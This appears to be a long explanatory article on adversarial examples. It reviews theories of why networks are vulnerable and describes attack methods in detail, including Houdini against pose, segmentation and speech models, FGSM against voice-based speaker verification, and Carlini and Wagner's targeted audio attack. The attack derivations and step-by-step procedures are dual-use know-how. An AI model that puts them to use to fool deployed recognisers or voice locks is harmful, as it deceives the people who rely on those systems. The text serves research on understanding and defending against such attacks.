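Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When an attacker applies FGSM to a linear classifier, such as the three-pixel one in the previous section, the score shifts by

ε × (average size of a weight) × (number of inputs)

The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε.

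Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.031. One input can shift the score by only 0.0003. If all the changes push the same way, however, the total shift is

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

If the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out. The average shift is then zero, with a standard deviation of

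√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

The aligned perturbation is 388 times as effective as a typical random one of the same size in both the L-infinity and L2 norms. This explains why random noise does so little harm and why training on it gives so little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of ±0.25 to every pixel during training, their digit classifier still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM's adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

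Engineers build deep networks, though nonlinear overall, largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, as evidence that networks are linear enough for small changes to add up. The linear approximation holds only over short distances, which is why lengthening FGSM's single step on ImageNet barely changed the error rate.

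Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised a more basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The calculation leaves out the score that the perturbation has to overcome, which is also a sum over all the inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the two sums grow in proportion as inputs are added. To test this, they enlarged handwritten threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. The larger images were no easier to attack. The L2 norm needed to make a linear classifier misread 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

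They also devised a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was either all black or all white. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could change its answer only by swapping black and white in the right half, which would change a person's answer too. Linearity and a large number of inputs are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. The classifier must also give weight to details that people ignore, and the linearity argument does not explain why it would.

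### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this sensitivity to the training data. It defines a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image to lower it as much as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds, and an attacker can reverse the non-robust ones without a person noticing.

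They tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they chose a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that gave all images of one class the same wrong label.
3. They computed a perturbation that made the classifier output the new label. Its L2 norm was at most 0.5, or about two brightness levels per pixel value.
4. They relabelled the image to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now carry the label "cat".
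5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second would have learned nothing about real cats from them. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy on the unaltered photographs, along with results for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

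| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with wrong labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned only the visible features would have labelled every dog a cat. Overfitting cannot explain the result, since the patterns held for photographs that neither classifier had seen.

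Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network that had been trained to resist attack. A new classifier given ordinary training on these images was also considerably resistant. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features, the resulting classifier had almost no resistance.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of the replies published the same year, Goh (2019) checked whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on ten features he could prove were robust. With the randomly labelled images, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features may account for part of the 63.3% in the table. It scored only 6.8% with the fixed-rule images, which is worse than guessing, so robust features don't explain the earlier result for those images.

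*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations contain no useful features. Nakkiran's attack pushed one network toward the target label while keeping ten separately trained networks on the correct one. It succeeded 98.6% of the time against the first network. Against a newly trained network it succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment, the new classifier scored 23.7% on the correct labels with PGD's perturbations and 2.5% with his own.

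Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that correcting a network's errors would not remove the examples that do come from such features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations, which taught networks nothing useful, failed to fool other networks, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer because networks share features.

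*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a later objection that is harder to answer. It found that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and it describes these features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. Training on robust features alone had worked for Ilyas and colleagues, but when Li, Wang and colleagues tried it without labels, AutoAttack still defeated most of the networks' robustness.

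### High dimension

Geometric arguments need no assumption about what the network has learned. In a space with very many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any large region. On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, only about one point in 20,000 is more than 0.01 away from a given hemisphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, any other region covering half the sphere has at least as many points within that distance. If a classifier gave wrong answers on half of such a sphere, nearly every correctly classified point would be within 0.01 of a misclassified one.

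*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities to show that image networks with random weights have adversarial examples, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reaches a similar conclusion about typical networks of this kind. These networks have learned nothing, so non-robust features in the data cannot cause their weakness. The proofs are less informative about trained networks. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and people are not fooled by the same pictures, so high dimension does not make the weakness inevitable.

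In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied trained networks instead. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until the network assigned a chosen label a probability above 0.9. They then estimated in how many directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

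In a simplified model, each direction that a region lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point. A region with 20 dimensions therefore lies at a squared distance of about 500, while one that extends in every direction lies at about 50. An attacker can reach the second kind with a smaller change. Among 18 networks tested, the ones with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better, though even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions.

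However, the comparison with people is uneven, because it counts every input that the network accepts, no matter how strange, but only the photographs in the dataset for people. A person would also recognise a cat through film grain, which can vary in thousands of directions. The high dimension may also be a result of the network's fragility rather than its cause. The starting noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, and if a small change is enough to produce a confident answer, most of that variation remains.

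### Limited data

Training images vary much more in some directions than in others, and they leave the network's behaviour largely undetermined in the directions where they vary little. Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary between two classes can tilt along those directions without reducing accuracy. Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. The rule "first number + 100 × second number > 0" classifies every image correctly, but an attacker can reverse its answer by changing the second number by slightly more than 0.01. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, removed the strongest adversarial examples.

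Nakkiran produced the same kind of weakness in a deep network. His images were all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 plus a little noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can solve this problem and withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 examples until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

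Limited data can thus cause the weakness even without non-robust features. It cannot be the only cause for photographs, because a new classifier learned patterns from the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues, and those patterns held for unseen images.

### Overlapping features inside the network

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store what they learn. The last layer of ResNet18 before its output represents each image by 512 numbers, from which the network must tell apart 1,000 ImageNet classes. It can give each class or other feature its own direction in the space of those numbers, but no more than 512 directions can all be at right angles. The rest must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the network reads feature j as

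aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

The summed interference from other features is usually small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "gibbon". This is the linearity argument applied to features instead of pixels, and it predicts which directions an attacker will use.

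*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction on small artificial networks. PGD's perturbations closely matched the directions the overlaps implied, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). When the hidden layer was wide enough to give each class a separate direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

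The evidence is weaker on real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

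Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause. In their artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18 they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, by measuring how well another network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of features. They could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to see whether that made it easier to attack.

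This work has made a limited form of the linearity argument stronger: many small effects add up along directions to which training has made the network sensitive. It also makes it less likely that non-robust features are a complete explanation, because the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

### Do the explanations hold for speech?

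At 16,000 measurements per second, 9.4 seconds of speech give a recogniser as many inputs as the image in the calculation above gives a classifier. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless concluded that linearity does not hold for audio. When they took one FGSM step toward a chosen transcript on DeepSpeech, the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off well short of success. They attributed this to the conversion to cepstral features and to the network's design, which passes information from frame to frame through many non-linear steps.

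That conclusion is too broad. A single step did produce untargeted adversarial examples for speech, and FGSM rarely reached a randomly chosen target label on ImageNet either. The contrast comes at least as much from whether the attack is targeted as from whether the input is sound or an image.

The relabelling experiments used images, so the evidence for non-robust features in speech is indirect. If recognisers shared such features, a perturbation computed for one should often work on another. *SoK* (2020), an overview of attacks on speech systems, reports thousands of targeted attempts, none of which transferred, even between recognisers that differed only in their random training seed. But an attempt succeeded only if the second recogniser produced the attacker's exact transcript, so the test could miss shared weaknesses that merely cause errors. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026),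 speech altered to fool a small Whisper model also caused errors in two recognisers of a different design, although this attack resynthesises the recording instead of adding a faint sound. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) found that attacks on a model's early layers, which represent sound more than meaning, transfer best. Any shared features are therefore more likely to be acoustic than linguistic.

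*Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) reports a result that fits the tilted boundary better. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often against small-vocabulary recognisers trained on speech without its high frequencies, and accuracy on normal speech did not fall. If the attacks had relied on useful features in those frequencies, removing them should have reduced accuracy somewhat. However, the paper did not test an attacker who knew about the filter, and such an attacker might have succeeded by using the remaining frequencies.

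## How did Cisse and colleagues attack the error measure itself?

A classifier gives one answer, which is either right or wrong. Many other systems produce an output with hundreds or thousands of parts, and any number of them can be wrong. Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked three systems of this kind, each with its own task loss:

- A speech recogniser writes a transcript, and engineers judge it by its WER.
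- A pose estimator marks a person's joints in a photograph. Engineers report the percentage of correct keypoints (PCKh), counting a joint as correct if the predicted point lies within half a head's length of the true one.
- A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Engineers use intersection over union. For the class "road", they divide the number of pixels correctly labelled road by the number that are road, or that the network labelled road, or both. The average over all classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

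PCKh and mIoU measure success, so the attacker tries to lower them. Like WER, they change in jumps. If a predicted wrist is 10 pixels from the true position and the limit is 30, moving it another 5 pixels away leaves PCKh unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Engineers therefore train these networks on smoother losses: CTC for speech, squared error for pose, and the negative log probability of each pixel's correct label for segmentation. These losses are only proxies for the measured error. An attacker can raise the segmentation loss by making the network more confident about a pixel it already mislabels, which doesn't increase the measured error. Cisse and colleagues point out that nobody had proved that optimising the CTC loss also optimises WER.

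Keshet, one of the four authors, had already worked on a surrogate with such a guarantee, the probit loss. It is the task loss averaged over many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its parameters. This average changes smoothly, but estimating its gradient stably takes hundreds to thousands of copies per step.

### The Houdini loss

Houdini needs only one copy, because it adds the randomness to a single number. Let g(x, y) be the score that the network gives to output y for input x. The decoder returns the output with the highest score. If y is the correct output and y′ a wrong one, then ℓ(y′, y) is the task loss that the network would incur by answering y′. The Houdini loss is

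H = P(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, y′)) · ℓ(y′, y)

where γ is a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The score depends on the task. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that for pose estimation, it is the product of the network's confidences at the chosen joint positions, and for segmentation, it is the product of the class probabilities over all pixels. For speech, it comes from the CTC probability of the transcript.

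Let the score gap g(x, y) − g(x, y′) be m. If a recogniser gets one word in four wrong, the task loss is 0.25. If its wrong transcript outscores the correct one by 1, m = −1. A standard normal variable exceeds −1 with probability 0.84, so H = 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.21.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so H is never larger than ℓ(y′, y). If y′ is the network's actual answer, its score is at least as high as that of y, and the probability is at least one half. H is then at least half the task loss, and it approaches the full task loss as the score of y′ rises further above that of y. Cisse and colleagues present this as Houdini's main advantage over the training losses.

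### From the loss to the input

The probability in the formula is the area under the bell curve to the right of m. The height of the curve at m is

φ(m) = e^(−m²/2) / √(2π)

If m grows by a tiny amount, the area loses a strip of that width and of height φ(m), so the area changes at the rate −φ(m). A higher score for the wrong output makes m smaller, and a higher score for the correct output makes it larger. This gives

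- ∂H/∂g(x, y′) = φ(m) · ℓ(y′, y),
- ∂H/∂g(x, y) = −φ(m) · ℓ(y′, y),

and zero for every other output. In the example, φ(−1) is 0.242, so both derivatives have a size of 0.242 × 0.25 = 0.06.

The task loss appears here only as a fixed number. The attacker computes it once for the pair y′ and y and never has to differentiate it. Backpropagation then carries the two derivatives through the network to the input:

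∇H = φ(m) · ℓ(y′, y) · (∇g(x, y′) − ∇g(x, y))

Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the wrong output's score at a rate of 3 and lowers the correct output's score at a rate of 1. The gradient entry for that pixel is 0.06 × (3 + 1) = 0.24. The attacker can use the full gradient in FGSM or any of the iterative methods described earlier.

For a single pair of outputs, φ(m) and ℓ(y′, y) are positive numbers that multiply the whole gradient, so they change its length but not its direction. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, and other methods rescale the gradient to a fixed length, so the two factors have no effect on the step. The attacker therefore moves in the same direction as with a plain difference of two scores, much as in Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. Cisse and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of the formula. The task loss can still influence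 the choice of y′, and it sets the weights if the attacker adds up several Houdini terms, such as one for each joint.

### Choosing a wrong answer

Before an attack, the network usually gives the correct answer, y. The task loss ℓ(y, y) is then zero, and so are H and its gradient. An untargeted attacker must therefore supply a different y′ to start the search. Cisse and colleagues suggest the output with the second-highest score.

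This weakens the guarantee, because with a supplied y′, H is a lower bound on the error that y′ would cause, which can be large while the network's actual error is still zero. H bounds the actual error only once the network outputs y′.

In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired output, uses the network's current output as y′, and lowers H. The gradient stays nonzero until the network gives the desired output.

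Cisse and colleagues also assume that the score gap is small, so that e^(−m²/2) is close to 1. They expect this of a trained network, but the factor shrinks quickly as the gap grows. At a gap of 4 it is e^(−8), or about 0.0003, which makes the gradient some 1,800 times smaller than at a gap of 1. Rescaling corrects this for a single pair of outputs, but it fails at a gap of 15, where the factor rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

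The scale of the scores therefore matters, most of all for speech. Cisse and colleagues do not state whether they used the CTC probability of a transcript or its logarithm. If they used probabilities, the assumption would hold, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. But an unrelated phrase has a probability so close to zero that its gradient practically vanishes, so the attack would push in the same direction as one on the CTC loss. If they used logarithms, the gap between the true transcript and an unrelated phrase could run into the hundreds. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to rescale the scores or leave out the bell-curve factor.

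### Joints and street scenes

Two of the three systems work on images, but neither is an image classifier. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* wrongly credits Houdini with adversarial images "for classification".

For pose estimation, Cisse and colleagues attacked an Hourglass network, then among the best available, on 3,000 validation images from MPII, a collection of photographs of people in everyday activities. For each joint, the network outputs a heatmap that scores every pixel as a possible position for that joint. They set y′ to the highest-scoring position outside the half-head limit. The task loss affects the attack through this choice, because any position inside the limit would still count as correct. They then moved the image along the rescaled gradient in steps of length 0.1.

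After 100 steps, PCKh had fallen from 89.4 to 0.57. The same number of steps on the training loss, the squared error of the heatmaps, reduced PCKh only to 24.12. In the first version of the paper, from July 2017, Cisse and colleagues add that the training loss did not achieve similar success even after 300 steps. They also say the resulting mistakes are ones that pose estimators commonly make, such as swapping left and right limbs or joining the limbs of several people. PCKh for one image fell from 81.25 to zero in 55 steps, although the predicted pose still looked plausible overall.

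For segmentation, they attacked the Dilation10 network on the validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table shows the distortion each loss required in both tasks, as the root-mean-square change per pixel. "Halfway" means half of the joints correct or half of the original mIoU. "At the end" means when the attack stopped improving or reached 300 steps.

| Task and attack | Training loss, halfway | Houdini, halfway | Training loss, at the end | Houdini, at the end |
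|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini's clearest advantage was in the untargeted pose attack, where it did more damage with about half the distortion. In segmentation it needed about 30% less distortion to halve the mIoU. For targeted attacks the gain was often small, and in the last column of the last row Houdini needed slightly more distortion. Two reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, saw little difference between the losses on the image tasks (NIPS, 2017). The conference version omits the table for pose and instead gives the scores after 100 steps, which show a much larger difference.

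None of these experiments isolates the effect of the task loss. Comparing Houdini with a plain difference of scores, using the same y′, would show whether Houdini's advantage comes from the error measure or only from contrasting two outputs.

The targeted attacks made one image produce the output of another. In the pose examples, the network predicted a lying pose for a standing person and the reverse. Four published examples took between 435 and 1,000 steps. Two matched every joint of the target pose, and two matched 87.5% of the joints. In segmentation, Cisse and colleagues made the network output the label map of a different street and, in one case, an outline of a minion, a cartoon character. These examples show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

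The fall from 89.4 to 0.57 became the paper's best-known result on images, and *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023) still cites it as evidence that pose estimators are fragile. However, in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), Shah, Jain and colleagues tested several networks on MPII and COCO, another image collection, and found pose estimators more robust than classifiers or segmentation networks. Single-step attacks had surprisingly little effect. Networks that output heatmaps, such as Hourglass, withstood attack better than networks that predict coordinates directly. The hips and the joints below them were the easiest to displace, and the head and neck the hardest. The two results are compatible, since Houdini took up to 100 steps to bring PCKh close to zero.

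### Speech recognition

Cisse and colleagues trained a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2. It takes spectrograms as input and has two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers that process the recording in both directions, and a final layer that outputs letters. It has no separate language model. Without an attack, its word error rate was 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

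Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 segments of LibriSpeech's clean test set, once with the CTC loss and once with Houdini. For Houdini, they set y′ to the phrase "Forty Two" for every recording. The attack was untargeted, so the recogniser did not have to output this phrase. These figures come from the conference version of the paper; the first version left the Houdini row of the results table empty.

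| Budget ε | WER with the CTC loss | WER with Houdini | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 1.4 |

The ratio understates the difference for small perturbations, because the recogniser makes some of these errors even without an attack. At ε = 0.05, the CTC attack added 8 percentage points to the original 12%, and Houdini added 34.5.

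This is the paper's strongest evidence for Houdini, but it is weaker evidence for attacking the task loss itself. The perturbation is limited in L-infinity norm, and the paper's formula for that norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so the WER factor has no effect on the perturbation when each recording has one fixed y′. Raising the CTC loss only pushes the recogniser away from the right phrase. Houdini probably did better because it also pushed the recogniser toward a particular wrong one.

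The character error rates in the same table are hard to reconcile with the word error rates. At the largest budget, Houdini caused a word error rate of 96.1% but a character error rate of only 12%. A hundred five-letter words, with spaces, contain about 600 characters, so 72 character errors would have to produce 96 word errors. A missing or extra space can spoil two words at once, but such errors would have to be very common. In the one transcript the paper prints from this attack, "a great saint saint francis" became "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss", which has far more than 12% of its characters wrong. The mismatch also appears without an attack, when the error rates are 1.5% for characters and 12% for words, so the two columns probably use different conventions. The comparison between the losses is still valid if both losses were scored in the same way.

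The targeted attacks largely failed. Cisse and colleagues ran them iteratively, starting each round from the previous round's adversarial example. In one case they tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier". The recogniser's output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which has three of the five target words right. In the other printed case, the output contained only three of the eight target words. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the transcript was wrong but not necessarily close to the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks are much harder against speech recognisers than against the two image systems. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had produced any transcript they chose using the CTC loss, so the choice of surrogate had not been the main obstacle.

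### From altered spectrogram to sound

*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) describes Houdini as an attack on the spectrogram, which is the recogniser's input. To play the result to a person or a phone, the attacker has to turn it back into a waveform. This is not straightforward, because a magnitude spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but not its phase (where each wave is in its cycle). The frames also overlap, so neighbouring columns partly describe the same sound. If an attacker changes the columns independently, there may be no waveform that exactly matches the altered spectrogram.

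Gong and Poellabauer conclude from this that the listener hears the distortion from the conversion as well as the perturbation, and that the smallest change to the features need not be the smallest change to the sound. They avoid both problems by perturbing the waveform directly.

Neither version of *Houdini* explains how Cisse and colleagues converted the spectrograms back to audio. A NIPS reviewer heard buzzing and other artefacts in the audio files submitted with the paper, suspected a poor conversion, and suggested the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the phases until they fit the magnitudes. The conference version does not mention the algorithm. The paper also gives no scale for the spectrogram values, so readers cannot convert an ε of 0.05 into decibels or compare it with the budgets of later attacks on waveforms.

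### The listening test

Cisse and colleagues used an ABX test, a standard method in audio research, to check whether people could hear the difference between original and adversarial recordings. A listener hears one of each, labelled A and B, then a third recording X that is a copy of one of them, and says which one X matches. A listener who guesses is right half the time on average.

About 100 people took part, and at least nine of them judged each of 100 adversarial examples. The paper reports that people could distinguish 53.73% of the examples and concludes that the difference from chance is not statistically significant, but it does not name a test or give the number of answers. The percentage must refer to individual answers, because a share of 100 examples would be a whole number.

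If the 900 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 900), or 1.67 percentage points, and the result would be 2.2 standard errors above chance. A deviation at least that large, in either direction, arises by luck about once in 40 tests, so the result would be significant at the usual 5% level. But the answers were not fully independent, since each example had several listeners and each listener presumably judged several examples. If this doubled the variance, the result would be only 1.6 standard errors above chance. The data therefore do not establish whether people could hear a difference, but they do show that any audible difference was slight. If listeners guessed whenever they did not hear it, they heard it in about 7.5% of trials.

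The test also covers less than the paper's conclusion implies. The 53.73% figure reappears in a comparison at ε = 0.05, which suggests that the test recordings used that budget. Houdini's WER at that budget was 46.5%, and there is no listening test for the budgets that produced WERs of 85% or 96%. The paper does not specify whether the "original" was the untouched recording or one converted to a spectrogram and back. If it was converted, both recordings would have contained the buzzing, which could have hidden the perturbation.

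The same comparison included the probit loss, with 20 noisy copies of the network. Probit caused more errors than Houdini, with a character error rate of 5.97% against 4.50%, but listeners could tell all of its adversarial examples from the originals. Cisse and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the parameters, which seemed to add white noise to the sound. Both losses had the same budget, so the L-infinity norm of a spectrogram is a poor guide to what people hear.

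### The Google Voice trial

Cisse and colleagues also played recordings in front of an Android phone and noted what the Google Voice application transcribed. They had computed the perturbations on their own recogniser and knew nothing about the internals of Google's. The paper prints two examples. Comparing the printed transcripts word by word gives these error rates:

| Recording | WER, original | WER, adversarial |
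|---|---|---|
| A sentence about reciting a poem (26 words) | 12% | 65% |
| A sentence about a graceful woman and her son (25 words) | 20% | 80% |

In the second recording, "silver candlesticks" became "filter count six". The wrong words often sound like the right ones. The application did not write "forty two" either time.

The paper presents this as proof that adversarial examples for speech transfer between models. Two examples cannot establish how often that happens, and the paper does not explain how they were selected. The trial also lacks a control, so random noise of the same loudness, or the buzzing from the conversion alone, might have produced some of the same errors, particularly through a loudspeaker. The trial does show that audio computed on one recogniser could badly disrupt another, which was new for speech in 2017.

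### Fooling a voice lock

Three of the four authors worked on a follow-up. In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) attacked a system that uses a speaker's voice to check whether they are who they claim to be. Banks use such systems to identify customers by telephone.

The network turns each recording into an embedding. It averages the embeddings of several recordings that the real customer made at enrolment, then measures the angle between that average and the embedding of the new recording. A small angle gives a high probability that the speaker is the same. The answer is yes or no, so the ordinary training loss works well enough and the attackers did not need Houdini. They used FGSM and changed only the new recording, because a real attacker could not alter the enrolment recordings.

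They trained four versions of the system on two collections of telephone-quality speech, YOHO and NTIMIT, using either mel spectrograms or cepstral features. A false acceptance means the system accepts the wrong person.

| System | Accuracy, before and after | False acceptances, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel | 85.5% → 37.5% | 1.5% → 69.8% |
| YOHO, cepstral | 87.5% → 25.8% | 4.9% → 94.6% |
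| NTIMIT, mel | 84.3% → 24.4% | 11.0% → 79.2% |
| NTIMIT, cepstral | 82.1% → 10.2% | 1.7% → 82.1% |

In these tests the attackers fed the altered features straight into the network. They also converted some examples to sound and tried them on a different system from the one used to compute them. Examples computed on the NTIMIT mel system raised the false acceptance rate of the YOHO cepstral system from 12% to 46%. When both systems were trained on YOHO and differed only in their features, the rate rose from 16% to 46%. These transfers are much better documented than the Google Voice trial, but the two systems in each transfer had the same basic design. They were also less accurate than a commercial product would need to be, which Kreuk and colleagues attributed to limited training data.

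Kreuk and colleagues do describe the conversion. They used the Griffin-Lim algorithm for both the adversarial and the original recordings, so their listening test separates the effect of the perturbation from that of the conversion. Eight people judged each of 50 pairs and were right 54% of the time. With 400 answers, that is 1.6 standard errors above chance, which is not clear evidence that people could hear the perturbation. The test did not measure whether the converted recordings sounded natural.

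### What later work took from Houdini

Researchers who cite Houdini have mostly adopted its aim but not its formula. Shah and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own, but say it lacks an in-depth analysis of pose estimators. Cisse also worked on defences, including Parseval networks and input transformations.

The clearest test of the idea behind Houdini came from segmentation. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, cite Houdini only in passing but start from the same mismatch between training loss and error measure. They show that the usual per-pixel loss has its largest gradients at the pixels that are already most wrong. An attacker who follows those gradients wastes effort on these pixels while others remain correct. One of their remedies is to leave pixels out of the gradient once the network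 mislabels them.

Croce and colleagues also explain why an attacker cannot target mIoU directly one image at a time. mIoU usually comes from pixel counts pooled over the whole test set, so the effect of one image depends on all the others. Cisse and colleagues had attacked the mIoU of individual images. Croce and colleagues instead attack an upper bound on mIoU. The intersection over union for a class can never exceed the share of that class's pixels that the network labels correctly, so mIoU can never exceed the average of these shares. Lowering that average far enough forces mIoU down. In practice, they give more weight to pixels from rarer classes, which requires only class counts from the training set.

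The weighted version of this attack aims at mIoU and the unweighted version at the share of correct pixels. They are otherwise identical, so comparing them provides the control that *Houdini* lacks. Both ran for 300 steps on an ordinarily trained network, with a budget of half a brightness level out of 255. The unweighted attack left 33.2% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 13.0%. The weighted attack left more pixels correct, 37.9%, but a lower mIoU, 10.1%. In most of the other settings too, the weighted attack reduced mIoU further than any other single attack. Aiming at the error measure therefore helps, though in this test it reduced mIoU by only about three more percentage points.

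## Can a recording be made to transcribe as any chosen sentence?

Cisse and colleagues could not make a recogniser output an exact chosen sentence, even one that sounded like the recording. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every attempt, with sentences picked at random. Other researchers have since repeated the result on newer recogniser designs, though not always with complete success. All of these attacks need the model's gradients. In the most recent work, researchers mostly look for sounds that work on speech the attacker has not yet heard, instead of tailoring a perturbation to one recording.

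### Searching for the waveform

The condition "DeepSpeech outputs the sentence t" is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with the CTC loss for t, written L below, and looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, t), subject to 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x) ≤ τ

The first term favours quiet perturbations, c sets the balance between the two terms, and τ is a loudness limit in decibels. The search goes as follows:

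1. The attacker sets τ high enough to allow a loud perturbation.
2. A forward pass through DeepSpeech gives the CTC loss for the target sentence.
3. A backward pass carries the gradient from that loss through the recurrent network and the cepstral features to every sample of the waveform.
4. The attacker updates all the samples together with Adam, a standard optimiser, and clips any that exceed the limit.
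5. When DeepSpeech outputs exactly t, the attacker lowers τ and continues from there. The search ends when it finds no quieter solution, or after 5,000 steps.

As in Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack on images, lowering the limit in rounds keeps the search from oscillating.

All 1,000 attempts (100 recordings with ten targets each) succeeded, with perturbations averaging −31 dB. If a recording peaks at 10,000 on the 16-bit scale, a perturbation at −31 dB peaks at about 280. Most of the perturbations (95%) lay between −15 and −45 dB, and one at −15 dB would peak at almost 1,800. Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, while longer recordings were easier to alter. Computing one adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics card, but computing ten at once reduced this to a few minutes each.

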